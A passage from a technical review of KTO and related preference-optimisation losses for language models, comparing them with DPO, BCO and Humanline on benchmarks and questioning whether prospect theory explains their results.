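| TyDi QA (questions in many languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged win rate) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

KTO's lead over DPO is large on GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and negligible on MMLU and HumanEval. On TyDi QA, KTO lost five points while DPO lost none. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, so the test probably had about 200 problems. Even with so few, KTO's 13.5-point lead would be unlikely to arise by chance. But DPO barely changed the GSM8K score, so the gap could partly reflect a DPO run that learned little.

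Ethayarajh and colleagues also used human judges to compare KTO with DPO. They took 256 prompts from the OpenAssistant test set and generated answers with two versions of Mistral 7B, one trained with each method. Workers at an annotation company chose between each model's answer and the one in the dataset. They skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, which left 214 comparisons for each model. The KTO model won 72.9% of them and the DPO model 62.1%, a significant difference at the 5% level. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant. The human result is more valuable because individual workers agreed with GPT-4 only about two-thirds of the time, but it comes from only one dataset and one small model.

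### Training on less data

The data in these experiments began as pairs, so KTO might have benefited from seeing a good and a bad answer to every prompt. To test this, Ethayarajh and colleagues threw away increasing shares of the good answers before training the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. With 90% of them gone, there was one good answer for every ten bad ones, and most bad answers were no longer paired with a good one. They raised the weight $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate. The model still outperformed the version trained with DPO on all the pairs.

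The discarded answers may still have been useful. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* also discarded examples, this time when training a diffusion language model. Removing good examples lowered the win rate much more than removing bad ones, even with the weights rebalanced.

A stricter test kept only one answer per prompt. On OpenAssistant, this cut the training data for Mistral 7B by 72%, and KTO still had a win rate of 63.1% as judged by GPT-4, against 60.0% for DPO on the full set of pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so KTO's lead could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports the claim that KTO can match DPO with far less data, but it is weak evidence that KTO does better.

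All these tests removed the second answer, but the remaining label still came from a comparison. An answer counted as bad because someone preferred another one, even if it was usable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this conversion naive and expect a more careful one to work better. Real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from users who decide for themselves when to click and what deserves approval, and the 2024 experiments don't reproduce that.

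On the other hand, the 2024 results may understate how well KTO can do, because Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate for both methods, and that rate is usually too low for KTO. They took the rate from the original DPO paper without tuning it for their own models, so a full search might have improved both methods.

### Comparisons by other groups

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) argues that results from papers that introduce new training methods are hard to compare, because each paper uses its own models, data and tests. Its experiments fix the model family, the data, the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, and vary only the loss. The methods' rankings change with model size. Using the same schedule for every loss keeps the comparison controlled, but it can put a loss that works best at a different learning rate at a disadvantage.

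Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) report the clearest result against KTO in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM model and Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning, again with GPT-4 as judge. On Anthropic-HH, KTO raised the win rate only about half as much as DPO did.

This result doesn't fit well with Ethayarajh and colleagues' advice on when to use each method. They recommend DPO for clean, consistent pairs, because KTO may underfit them, and KTO for noisy or contradictory ones. Anthropic-HH contains judgements from many people, so KTO should have done well on it. One possible explanation is that Jung and colleagues kept the same hyperparameters across all their experiments, which would have held KTO back if the learning rate suited DPO. They were also proposing a rival loss for binary labels, called BCO, which may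 have influenced the comparison. But KTO's advantage evidently doesn't carry over to every noisy dataset.

In mathematics, KTO has done better. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, compared plain KTO with IRPO, a variant of DPO that adds a term to raise the probability of the preferred answer directly. Most of the team worked at Meta. They trained in rounds. In each round, the current model wrote eight solutions to every problem, and a rule compared the final answers with the known one to label each solution correct or incorrect. Both methods used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and balanced numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at 53.4%. (Step-KTO is the team's own extension of KTO.)

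| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRPO | 58.2 | 57.2 | 55.4 |
| KTO | 56.2 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| Step-KTO | 59.4 | 63.6 | 63.2 |

KTO improved in each round, while IRPO peaked after the first. KTO led by 5.2 points after three rounds, but a developer using IRPO could have stopped after round one. The three-round KTO model led the one-round IRPO model by 2.4 points, or 12 problems. With 70-billion-parameter models and a single round, KTO led by 1.2 points on Llama 3.1 and tied on Llama 3.3.

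The most recent comparison, *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers programming and uses a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for KTO and half that for DPO. It trains three code models with 1.5, 3 and 6.7 billion parameters and tests each on seven benchmarks. Plain KTO beat DPO in seven of the 21 comparisons, lost in six and tied in eight, and no gap exceeded 2.4 percentage points. All three models had already gone through extensive instruction tuning, which may have left little for either loss to improve.

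### Labels for parts of an answer

A checker can label the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. If a solution has nine correct steps and one slip, its final answer is probably wrong, and KTO then makes all ten steps less probable. To address this, Lin and colleagues add a second KTO loss on the individual steps. Each step has its own log-ratio and label, the steps have a separate reference point, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. The rule still checks the final answer, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judges whether each step is correct by comparing the steps with a reference solution.

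Lin and colleagues report that Step-KTO raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 53.4% to 63.2%, but the lower figure is the starting model's. Plain KTO, which uses no step labels, already reached 60.6%, so the step labels account for at most 2.6 points. They had an even smaller effect on the reasoning itself. Another language model checked the solutions with correct final answers and found a faulty step in 27.3% of them before training, 21.1% after plain KTO and 19.9% after Step-KTO. On AMC23, a harder test, Step-KTO solved 47.5% of the problems and plain KTO 35.0%, but the test has only 40 problems, so the difference is five problems.

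Nechnech and colleagues apply the same idea to programs, where a step is a function. A larger model first rewrites a known solution as several functions, and a code model writes tests for each. The model being trained then fills in the function bodies. To label a function, the pipeline inserts it into the known solution and runs its tests, so a bug elsewhere in the program can't affect the result. The whole program gets a second label from the original tests.

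Suppose a program has four functions and only the last is faulty. At the start of training, every log-ratio equals its reference point, so every KTO weight is 1/4. The program fails, so the whole-program loss pushes all four functions down with weight 1/4. The function loss averages over the four functions, so each label pushes its function up or down with weight 1/16. If both losses use the same $\beta$ and default weights, their sum pushes each correct function down with weight 3/16 and the faulty one with weight 5/16. With the function labels, the correct code is still pushed down, but less than the faulty function.

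The labels seem to mark the functions that contain the bugs. When Nechnech and colleagues replaced the functions marked faulty in failing programs with correct versions, 74.9% of the programs passed, compared with 32.9% when they replaced the same number of functions at random. GPT-5.4 mini was a poor substitute for running the tests. It agreed with the test results on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones, and training on its labels gave worse models. Step-KTO's step labels also come from a language model, so they may be unreliable too, although language models may not judge mathematics and code equally well.

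Function labels improved the trained models modestly, raising the pass rate on BigCodeBench Hard by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points over plain KTO. Nechnech and colleagues report this as a relative improvement of up to 11.5%, but the benchmark has 148 problems, so each model solved only one or two more. The direction of the effect was the same across three random seeds.

### Diffusion language models

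Since diffusion language models don't provide exact log-probabilities, *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* estimates them for the KTO loss. The training code hides a random selection of the answer's tokens, measures how well the model predicts them, and averages over several such selections. It uses the same selections for the policy and the reference model, so some of the random error cancels when it subtracts one estimate from the other.

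The experiments used LLaDA, an instruction-tuned diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. A GPT-4o mini judge preferred the KTO-trained model's answers to the original model's in 65.9% of comparisons after training on a dataset of about 13,500 labelled examples, and in 62.3% after training on UltraFeedback. A second judge gave similar figures. The preferred answers in the two datasets beat the original model's in 70.1% and 61.6% of comparisons, so KTO brought the model close to the quality of the answers it learned from.

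These win rates show that KTO works on diffusion models, but they don't compare it with training on pairs. The nearest comparison is LLaDA 1.5, which its developers trained on about 350,000 pairs with an adaptation of DPO. It scored 57.2% and 60.3% on the same tests. The paper warns that the data differ too much for a fair comparison. The KTO models also had an advantage, because their training examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts.

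### KTO and online reinforcement learning

DPO and KTO usually learn from a fixed set of answers. Online methods have the model write new answers during training and learn from their scores. The best known are GRPO and PPO, which is the usual algorithm in the older procedure with a separate scoring model. Both compare each answer's score with an expected score. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) explains that PPO gets the expected score by training a second network to predict it, while GRPO uses the mean score of the answers that the current model generates.

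GRPO's baseline is close to the average reward of the policy's own answers, which is what KTO's reference point represents at the optimum. GRPO measures this average directly by sampling, whereas KTO relies on a rough microbatch estimate. There is therefore much less reason to use KTO when a checker can easily score any number of new answers, as in mathematics and code. KTO remains useful when the labels come from people who have already given their verdicts and can't rate thousands of new answers during training. The rounds that Lin and colleagues used fall in between, since the model learns from a fixed set of solutions within each round and writes new ones after it.

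There is little direct evidence on how KTO compares with online methods. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) compared KTO with PPO on two benchmarks that test whether a model calls software tools correctly. KTO scored between 52 and 97 on the various measures and PPO between 1 and 18. PPO's low scores suggest that its run failed outright, which the paper partly attributes to a scoring model that didn't generalise beyond its training data. The result illustrates a practical risk of PPO but doesn't show how KTO compares with a well-run version. The evidence on DPO is clearer. According to the textbook chapter on preference methods in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult tasks with careful tuning and fresh samples. The same may well be true of KTO, because it also relies on a fixed dataset.

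The independent comparisons give developers who already have pairs no general reason to prefer KTO to DPO. KTO's main advantage is still that it works without pairs. Most published uses come from research teams, including those at Meta, LinkedIn and Seoul National University whose work on mathematics, diffusion models and code is described above. Their papers report experiments on models of up to 70 billion parameters, and none describes a deployed product trained with KTO.

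## Does KTO work because it models human psychology?

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that losses such as DPO and KTO work partly because they reflect the biases with which people judge outcomes. Their experiments show fairly convincingly that the shape of KTO's value function matters. The psychological explanation has much weaker support, because a curve of that shape also helps a model cope with noisy labels, and the model got worse when the weights on good and bad outputs came close to the loss aversion that Tversky and Kahneman measured.

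### The family of human-aware losses

The argument starts from a definition. Let $r(x,y)$ be an answer's implied reward, which is its log-ratio times a constant, and let $Q$ be a distribution over comparison answers to the same prompt. Let $v$ be a value function that never decreases. A loss is a *human-aware loss*, or HALO, if we can write it as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[a_{x,y}\;v\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim Q}[r(x,y')]\big)\Big]+C_D$$

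The average over $Q$ is the reference point, and $C_D$ is a constant that depends only on the data. The weight $a_{x,y}$ is negative when training should raise the answer's value and positive when it should lower it. For KTO, $Q$ is the policy, $v(z)$ is $\sigma(\beta z)$, and the weight is $-\lambda_D$ for a good answer and $+\lambda_U$ for a bad one.

DPO fits the definition too. Set $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, $v(z)=\log\sigma(z)$, $a=-1$ and $C_D=0$, and let $Q$ put all its probability on the rejected answer $y_l$. The reference point is then $r(x,y_l)$, and the term for the preferred answer $y_w$ becomes

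$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is the DPO loss. Read this way, DPO assumes that people take the rejected answer as the normal level and value the preferred one by how far it rises above that.

To test whether membership in the family matters, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models with two members, DPO and a version of PPO that learns from a fixed dataset, and two losses outside the family, CSFT and SLiC. CSFT trains the model to imitate all the answers, each with a marker for good or bad in front of it, so that a user can later ask for good ones. SLiC trains the model to make the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one by a set margin. Models trained with the two members had higher win rates, but the difference was statistically significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more.

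That result fits the theory, but the four losses can differ in many ways. DPO and PPO both compare the policy with a reference model and the other two losses don't, so the reference model alone could explain the gap. The PPO version also needed several changes to train stably, including a KL penalty.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that you can't infer from people's preferences how much they value an answer. In the running example, A has a reward of 1.182 and the reference point is 1.040, so with $\beta=1$ A's value is 0.536. Adding 2 to the reward of every answer to the prompt leaves every preference and the optimal policy unchanged, but if the reference point stays at 1.040, A's value rises to 0.895. A loss that only fits preferences is the same in both cases, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may be why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges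 than with GPT-4.

KTO can't distinguish them either. At the optimum, its reference point is the average reward of the policy's answers. That average also rises by 2, so A's value in the KTO loss is still 0.536. The theorem is right that preferences leave out some information, but KTO doesn't recover it.

### What happens when the curve changes

The best evidence for KTO's design comes from changing one part of the loss at a time. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this with the Zephyr model and UltraFeedback, the setting of their most striking comparison with DPO:

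| Version | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDi QA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| No reference model ($\lambda_D=1.75$) | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 |
| Curve concave everywhere | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| Straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |

The concave version replaces $\sigma$ with $\log\sigma$, the curve that DPO uses. The two curves differ mainly for losses, where only $\sigma$ flattens, as the value function in prospect theory does. This change alone lowered the score by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard.

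It also left a model that scores within 2.5 points of the DPO one on all four tests in the table, and on MMLU and HumanEval. The concave version still uses KTO's reference point and still treats each answer separately, so in this experiment KTO's curve, which is borrowed from psychology, accounts for nearly all of its lead over DPO.

The reference point has less support. Fixing it at zero lowered the GSM8K score by 4.0 points, probably about eight problems, and the BIG-Bench Hard score by 3.6 points. Both drops are in the direction the theory predicts, but differences of that size could easily arise by chance with one model trained on one dataset.

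When the value function was a straight line, the score on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed. A straight line never flattens, so training keeps pushing a bad answer down just as hard however improbable it has become. Oddly, this model still beat DPO on GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2.

In another run, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 stretched the curve so much that it was nearly straight over a wide range. At a distance of 50 from the reference point, an answer keeps 94% of the maximum gradient weight, compared with 3% at the usual $\beta$. Someone with such a value function would be almost indifferent to risk, yet the model scored 54.0 on GSM8K and 49.8 on BIG-Bench Hard, close to standard KTO. The gradual loss of sensitivity near the reference point therefore seems to matter little. The model probably avoids the collapse seen with a straight line either because the curve still flattens far from the reference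 point or simply because a small $\beta$ makes the gradients smaller.

### A bounded curve is useful anyway

Statisticians often use bounded losses when some of their data are wrong, because they limit the damage any one observation can do. Suppose a rater meant to give a thumbs-down but pressed thumbs-up, and the policy has already made the answer very improbable, with $\beta$ times its distance from the reference point at −6. Under the concave curve, this example's loss is 6.0, nearly nine times the loss at the reference point. Under KTO's curve, it is 0.998, about twice the loss at the reference point. The gradients differ even more (see the earlier comparison of KTO and DPO weights).

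UltraFeedback probably contains many misleading labels, because splitting a preference pair into two binary labels marks one answer as bad even when both are excellent. A loss that gives little weight to the examples that are hardest to fit should do well on such data, whether or not it was derived from a model of human psychology.

Ethayarajh and colleagues, who recommend KTO for noisy data, make this argument themselves. It uses only the shape of the curve from prospect theory. We could test it by training on artificial labels from a known reward function and gradually adding errors. If noise explains KTO's advantage, the concave curve should perform as well as KTO's when the labels are perfect.

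The tests that most strongly favour KTO's curve fit the psychological explanation poorly. A school mathematics problem has a right answer, so a model's score on it doesn't depend on how anyone perceives gains and losses. If the value function worked by capturing human satisfaction, the clearest improvement should appear when people judge the answers. KTO did beat DPO in the one human evaluation, but Ethayarajh and colleagues didn't repeat it with the altered curves.

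### How closely does KTO follow people?

Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a value function for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". There is no obvious reason why a reader's satisfaction should level off as text improves at the same rate as a gambler's does as winnings grow, or why the reader's reference point should be an average over everything the model might have written.

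KTO also drops loss aversion, the best-known finding of prospect theory. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which adapts the HALO idea to continuous control (tasks where a system chooses quantities such as a force or a steering angle), describes the value function as weighting gains differently from losses. But KTO's default weights treat the two equally, and the recommended range for imbalanced data favours gains, the reverse of loss aversion.

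Ethayarajh and colleagues tried several weights on UltraFeedback, where good and bad examples are equally common. They kept $\lambda_U$ at 1 and varied $\lambda_D$:

| $\lambda_D$ | Weight of bad relative to good | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

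The setting in the top row, the closest to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, lost 22 points on BIG-Bench Hard. Equal weights did best on both tests. These benchmarks may not measure user satisfaction, and a loss-averse model might still annoy its users less often. But if they don't measure it, they also can't count as evidence that the rest of the value function matches human psychology.

KTO also departs from prospect theory by replacing the power curve with a logistic. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for numerical stability, but they could have achieved stability while staying closer to the theory. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposed a value function that keeps the shape of prospect theory's curve but has a finite slope at the reference point. A small constant $\varepsilon$ controls how much the function differs from the original curve, which it approaches as $\varepsilon$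 shrinks to zero. For example, $(z+0.01)^{0.88}-0.01^{0.88}$ has a slope of about 1.5 at zero, while $z^{0.88}$ has an infinite slope there.

A curve like that would have no ceiling or floor, though, so it would offer little protection against wrong labels. Training KTO with it would be a good test of the two explanations. The more faithful curve should do at least as well as the logistic if the psychological account is correct, and worse if the benefit comes from the bound.

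### How broad is the family?

The definition requires only that $v$ never decreases, so it allows curves that look nothing like prospect theory's, including a straight line. The version of KTO that uses a straight line, which scored 6.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, is therefore also a human-aware loss.

PPO-Clip, the standard form of PPO, is a more important case. For each token, it divides the policy's probability by an older copy's and multiplies the result by the *advantage*, a measure of how much better the answer scored than expected. When the advantage is positive, clipping caps the ratio at a limit such as 1.2, so the value function is $\min(e^{z},\,1+\varepsilon)$, where $z$ is the log of the ratio and $\varepsilon$ now sets the limit. This function rises more and more steeply until it reaches the limit and then goes flat, whereas prospect theory's curve for gains rises less and less steeply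 from the start.

PPO-Clip has no reference point in its formula, so the proof constructs one equal to zero by mixing the policy with the older copy in the proportion that makes the average log-ratio zero. If we treat the answers in the running example as single tokens, the mixture is 54% policy and 46% reference model. The construction is mathematically valid, but nobody claims that readers compare an answer with such a mixture.

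A family this broad is useful for designing losses because it separates the choice of value function from the choice of reference point. It is less useful for explaining why they work. DPO, KTO and PPO all belong to it but imply different value functions, so they can't all accurately model the same person.

The direct way to settle the question would be to measure how people value text relative to a reference point, but no published experiment seems to have done this. Researchers could show people the same answer after a run of worse ones and after a run of better ones, and see how much the ratings change. They could also ask people to choose between a guaranteed middling answer and a gamble between an excellent one and a useless one, as Tversky and Kahneman did with money. The results would give a value function for text to compare with KTO's logistic function.

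### Humanline and the perception of probability

KTO leaves out prospect theory's weighting function, which describes how people misperceive probabilities. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restore it in *Humanline* and use it to explain why online methods such as GRPO usually outperform offline methods such as DPO and KTO, and to design better offline methods.

The weighting function applies to the probability $a$ of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one:

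$$\Omega(a)=\frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma}+(1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma=1$, people perceive probabilities correctly, but for most people $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose a gamble pays $100 with a probability of 20% and $50 with a probability of 60%. If $\gamma=0.6$, the 20% chance of $100 feels like 26%, and the 80% chance of at least $50 feels like 60%. The $50 prize gets the difference, 60% − 26% = 34%, so people give too much weight to the best outcome and too little to the ordinary one.

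Liu and colleagues apply this to answers, with the log-ratio as the outcome. They show that the training data give a good estimate of the value people get from the model if the data follow the perceived probabilities closely enough. Answers the policy has just written follow its actual probabilities, which are a rough guide to the perceived ones. Answers from a weaker or stronger model can differ much more from the perceived probabilities. In their account, this is why online training works better.

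But the argument for online data doesn't depend on people misperceiving anything. With $\gamma=1$, the policy's own answers would follow the perceived probabilities exactly, and the argument would be even stronger. We therefore can't use the advantage of online training to judge whether the distortion matters.

### Clipping as a human bias

The more surprising claim is that clipping in PPO and GRPO, which its inventors introduced to stabilise training, reproduces a bias in human perception. Liu and colleagues begin with rejection sampling, a way to draw from one distribution and discard some of the draws so that the rest follow another. Under several approximations, the perceived probability of a long answer is its real probability raised to the power $\gamma$. To imitate sampling from this distribution, the method rejects a token if

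$$\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}<M\,B,$$

where $y_t$ is the token, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, $M$ is an upper limit on the ratio, and $B$ is a random number between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution with parameters $\gamma$ and 1. A second condition does the same with the ratio upside down, and the general method lets both Beta distributions take any parameters. Rejected tokens stay in the answer but contribute nothing to the gradient.

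If the random numbers always take the same value, the two conditions reduce to a fixed range, and only tokens with ratios inside it count. With limits of $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, this is the clipped part of the PPO and GRPO loss.

The proof is correct, but it removes the randomness by letting both parameters of the Beta distribution go to infinity. The link to human perception requires the first parameter to be $\gamma$, which is at most 1, and the second to be 1. With $\gamma=0.6$, the random number has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so it is far from constant. Clipping and the human bias therefore belong to the same flexible family of rejection rules, but the formula for human perception doesn't produce clipping.

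### What the humanline versions achieved

The method makes two changes to an existing loss. *Humanline syncing* copies the policy from the previous step into the reference model every $k$ steps, on the reasoning that people's standards change as the model improves. *Humanline clipping* limits each token's log-ratio before it enters the loss, normally to between −1.5 and 1.5. If an answer has three tokens with log-ratios of 0.4, −2.1 and 0.3, clipping changes the total from −1.4 to −0.8 and stops the middle token from affecting the gradient.

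Liu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback prompts and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The main figures below correct for the judge's bias toward long answers, and the figures in brackets are the raw win rates.

| Loss | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) |
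| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) |

On the corrected measure, the humanline versions closed essentially the whole gap with online training. The raw win rates were less favourable, especially for KTO, which gained only 0.6 points while its answers became 15% shorter. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained with DPO showed the same pattern. Its humanline version matched online training on the corrected measure (67.5% against 66.5%) but trailed it on raw win rate (61.4% against 74.2%).

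Offline GRPO with humanline took less than a sixth of the time of online GRPO. In mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model normally gets fresh solutions at every training step. With humanline GRPO, it reached the same 59.3% on MATH-500 when it got them only every 64 steps, in correspondingly larger batches. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse on that schedule. Syncing at every step made the mathematics runs collapse, so those runs used a $k$ between 12 and 24.

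The method doesn't work with all data. When the Gemma model was trained on answers from the smaller Llama model, humanline DPO reached only 56.3%. Liu and colleagues found that offline data work well when the reference model already assigns them fairly high probability.

### Perception or statistics?

A purely statistical account also predicts most of these results. Clipping prevents a few tokens with extreme ratios from dominating an update. Updating the reference model to follow the policy lets the policy keep improving as it moves further from its starting point. Data to which the model assigns high probability resemble its own outputs.

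Several details favour this simpler account. Syncing produced most of the improvement, and it has the loosest connection to the weighting function. Random rejection, which is closer to the theory, did no better than fixed clipping and was less stable. Changing the clipping limits made little difference. Also, no human judged the answers. A reward model scored the instruction data, GPT-4.1 judged the results and a rule checked the mathematics. Liu and colleagues suggest that perceptual biases may help in mathematics because the reasoning is still in human language. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute.

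Frequent syncing also reduces the effect of the curvature in KTO's value function. When the reference model stays close to the policy, log-ratios stay small, and the logistic curve is almost straight near the reference point. If humanline KTO worked equally well with a linear value function, diminishing sensitivity would explain little of its success.

To separate the perceptual explanation from the statistical one, researchers would first need to measure the distortion. They could show people samples of a model's answers, ask how often the model produces one as good or as bad as a given example, and compare the estimates with the true frequencies. Liu and colleagues assume that the distortion has the same shape as it does for money, because measuring it over all possible outputs is intractable. However, a test with a few grades of quality would be manageable.

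They also raise the possibility of setting $\gamma$ separately for each person, which suggests a sharper test. Researchers could train one model with a person's measured $\gamma$ and another with a value that distorts probabilities in the opposite direction, rejecting the same share of tokens in both. If perception matters, people should prefer the model trained with their own $\gamma$, while an automatic checker should find no difference. If clipping only stabilises training, people should have no preference either.

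## Can binary labels be used without a model of human psychology?

A thumbs-up can serve as the label in a classification problem, with no value function borrowed from psychology. Jung and colleagues used this idea in Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), an alternative to KTO, and showed how it relates to DPO. A newer method, Direct Density Ratio Optimization (DDRO), is designed to recover the distribution of answers that people approve of, whatever rule they use to judge them. Instead of prospect theory, both methods rely on assumptions about where the labelled answers came from. These assumptions are easier to check than a theory of perception, but they are often false.

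### The language model as a classifier

A binary classifier gives each example a score, called the *logit*, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability. In BCO, the logit is the answer's implied reward, $\beta$ times its log-ratio, so the language model itself acts as the classifier. Training minimises the *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label.

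Let $a$ be the implied reward of a good answer and $b$ that of a bad answer to the same prompt. Their combined cross-entropy is

$$-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(-b)=\log\big[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})\big]=\log\big(1+e^{-(a-b)}+e^{-a}+e^{b}\big).$$

The DPO loss on the same pair is $\log(1+e^{-(a-b)})$. The cross-entropy has two extra positive terms inside the logarithm, so it is a strict upper bound on the DPO loss. Reducing it far enough therefore forces the DPO loss down too.

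Each half of the cross-entropy involves only one answer, so a developer can estimate the first half from good answers and the second from bad ones. The sum is an upper bound on the DPO loss for paired data, even if no pairs were collected, as long as the good and bad labels come from the same mix of prompts.

In the running example, with $\beta=1$, suppose raters mark A good and C bad. Their implied rewards are 0.182 and −0.693, so the two extra terms are 0.833 and 0.5. The cross-entropy is 1.011, and the DPO loss is 0.348.

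### Shifting the reward

Jung and colleagues tighten the bound by subtracting a constant $\delta$ from both implied rewards. The DPO loss doesn't change, because it depends only on their difference, but the extra terms become $e^{-(a-\delta)}$ and $e^{b-\delta}$. Their product is $e^{-(a-b)}$ for every $\delta$, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, which happens here at the midpoint, $\delta=(a+b)/2$.

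For A and C the midpoint is −0.255. Using it as the shift barely improves the bound. The cross-entropy falls from 1.011 to 0.996, which is still nearly three times the DPO loss.

As the gap between good and bad answers grows, the bound gets tighter in absolute terms but looser in relative terms. With the best shift and a gap of 6, the cross-entropy is 0.097 and the DPO loss is 0.0025, a ratio of 39 to 1. BCO therefore keeps widening gaps that DPO would barely change. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that minimising an upper bound isn't always equivalent to minimising the original loss.

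With unpaired data there is no midpoint for each prompt. BCO uses a single $\delta$ for the whole dataset, halfway between the average implied reward of the good answers and that of the bad ones, and smooths it with a moving average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[-\log\sigma(r-\delta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[-\log\sigma(\delta-r)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the implied reward. BCO drops the psychology of gains and losses, but it still assumes a simple logistic model of the rater. In this model, people approve an answer with probability $\sigma(r(x,y)-t)$, where $r(x,y)$ is the true reward and $t$ is their threshold. The correct shift for a prompt is then $t-\beta\log Z(x)$, so one $\delta$ is right for every prompt only if people are stricter on exactly those prompts where the model can get a higher reward.

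### Does the curve or the baseline matter more?

Unlike KTO, BCO doesn't reduce an example's weight when the model's score for it strongly contradicts the label. It also uses a different baseline. Jung and colleagues found that KTO's baseline, an estimated reference point, fell to zero early in a run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and stayed there. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected this after supervised fine-tuning on the same good answers and considered it harmless.

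Jung and colleagues argue that preventing the baseline from going below zero does harm. The average log-ratio over the reference model's own answers is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. In the running example it is 0.5 × 0.182 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−0.693) = −0.047. A baseline held at zero is then too high, so the loss overstates how far bad answers have been lowered and understates how far good ones have been raised. BCO's $\delta$ can become negative. Using it changes the gradient weights for A and C from 0.455 and 0.333 to 0.392 each, so the loss pushes C down harder and A up less.

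If the log-ratios of all labelled answers fall by the same amount, $\delta$ falls with them and the BCO loss stays the same. BCO therefore shares a weakness of DPO, in that its loss can decrease while approved answers become less probable.

To test the shift, Jung and colleagues also trained with $\delta$ fixed at zero. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and two paired datasets, UltraFeedback and Capybara, with GPT-4o judging the answers. The unshifted version and KTO generally did worse than DPO, while BCO roughly matched DPO in most cases. When KTO's reference point is zero, it differs from the unshifted version only in its curve, so the baseline apparently mattered more than the curve. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments, however, the curve accounted for nearly all of KTO's lead over DPO.

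The learning rate may explain the conflict. Jung and colleagues used $5\times10^{-7}$ for every loss, a tenth of the rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. At that rate the log-ratios probably stay near zero, where both curves have almost constant slopes. Response length may also have influenced the judge. On Capybara, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 417 tokens per response after BCO and 387 after DPO, but 323 after KTO and 324 after the unshifted version.

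### Labels that come from ratings

All the binary labels in those tests came from comparisons. HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, allows a more natural test. Jung and colleagues counted a 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. For DPO, they paired the two answers to each prompt and dropped ties. The table shows judged win rates for two instruction-tuned models, with AlpacaEval 2 corrected for length:

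| | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, ArenaHard | Qwen 2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B, ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
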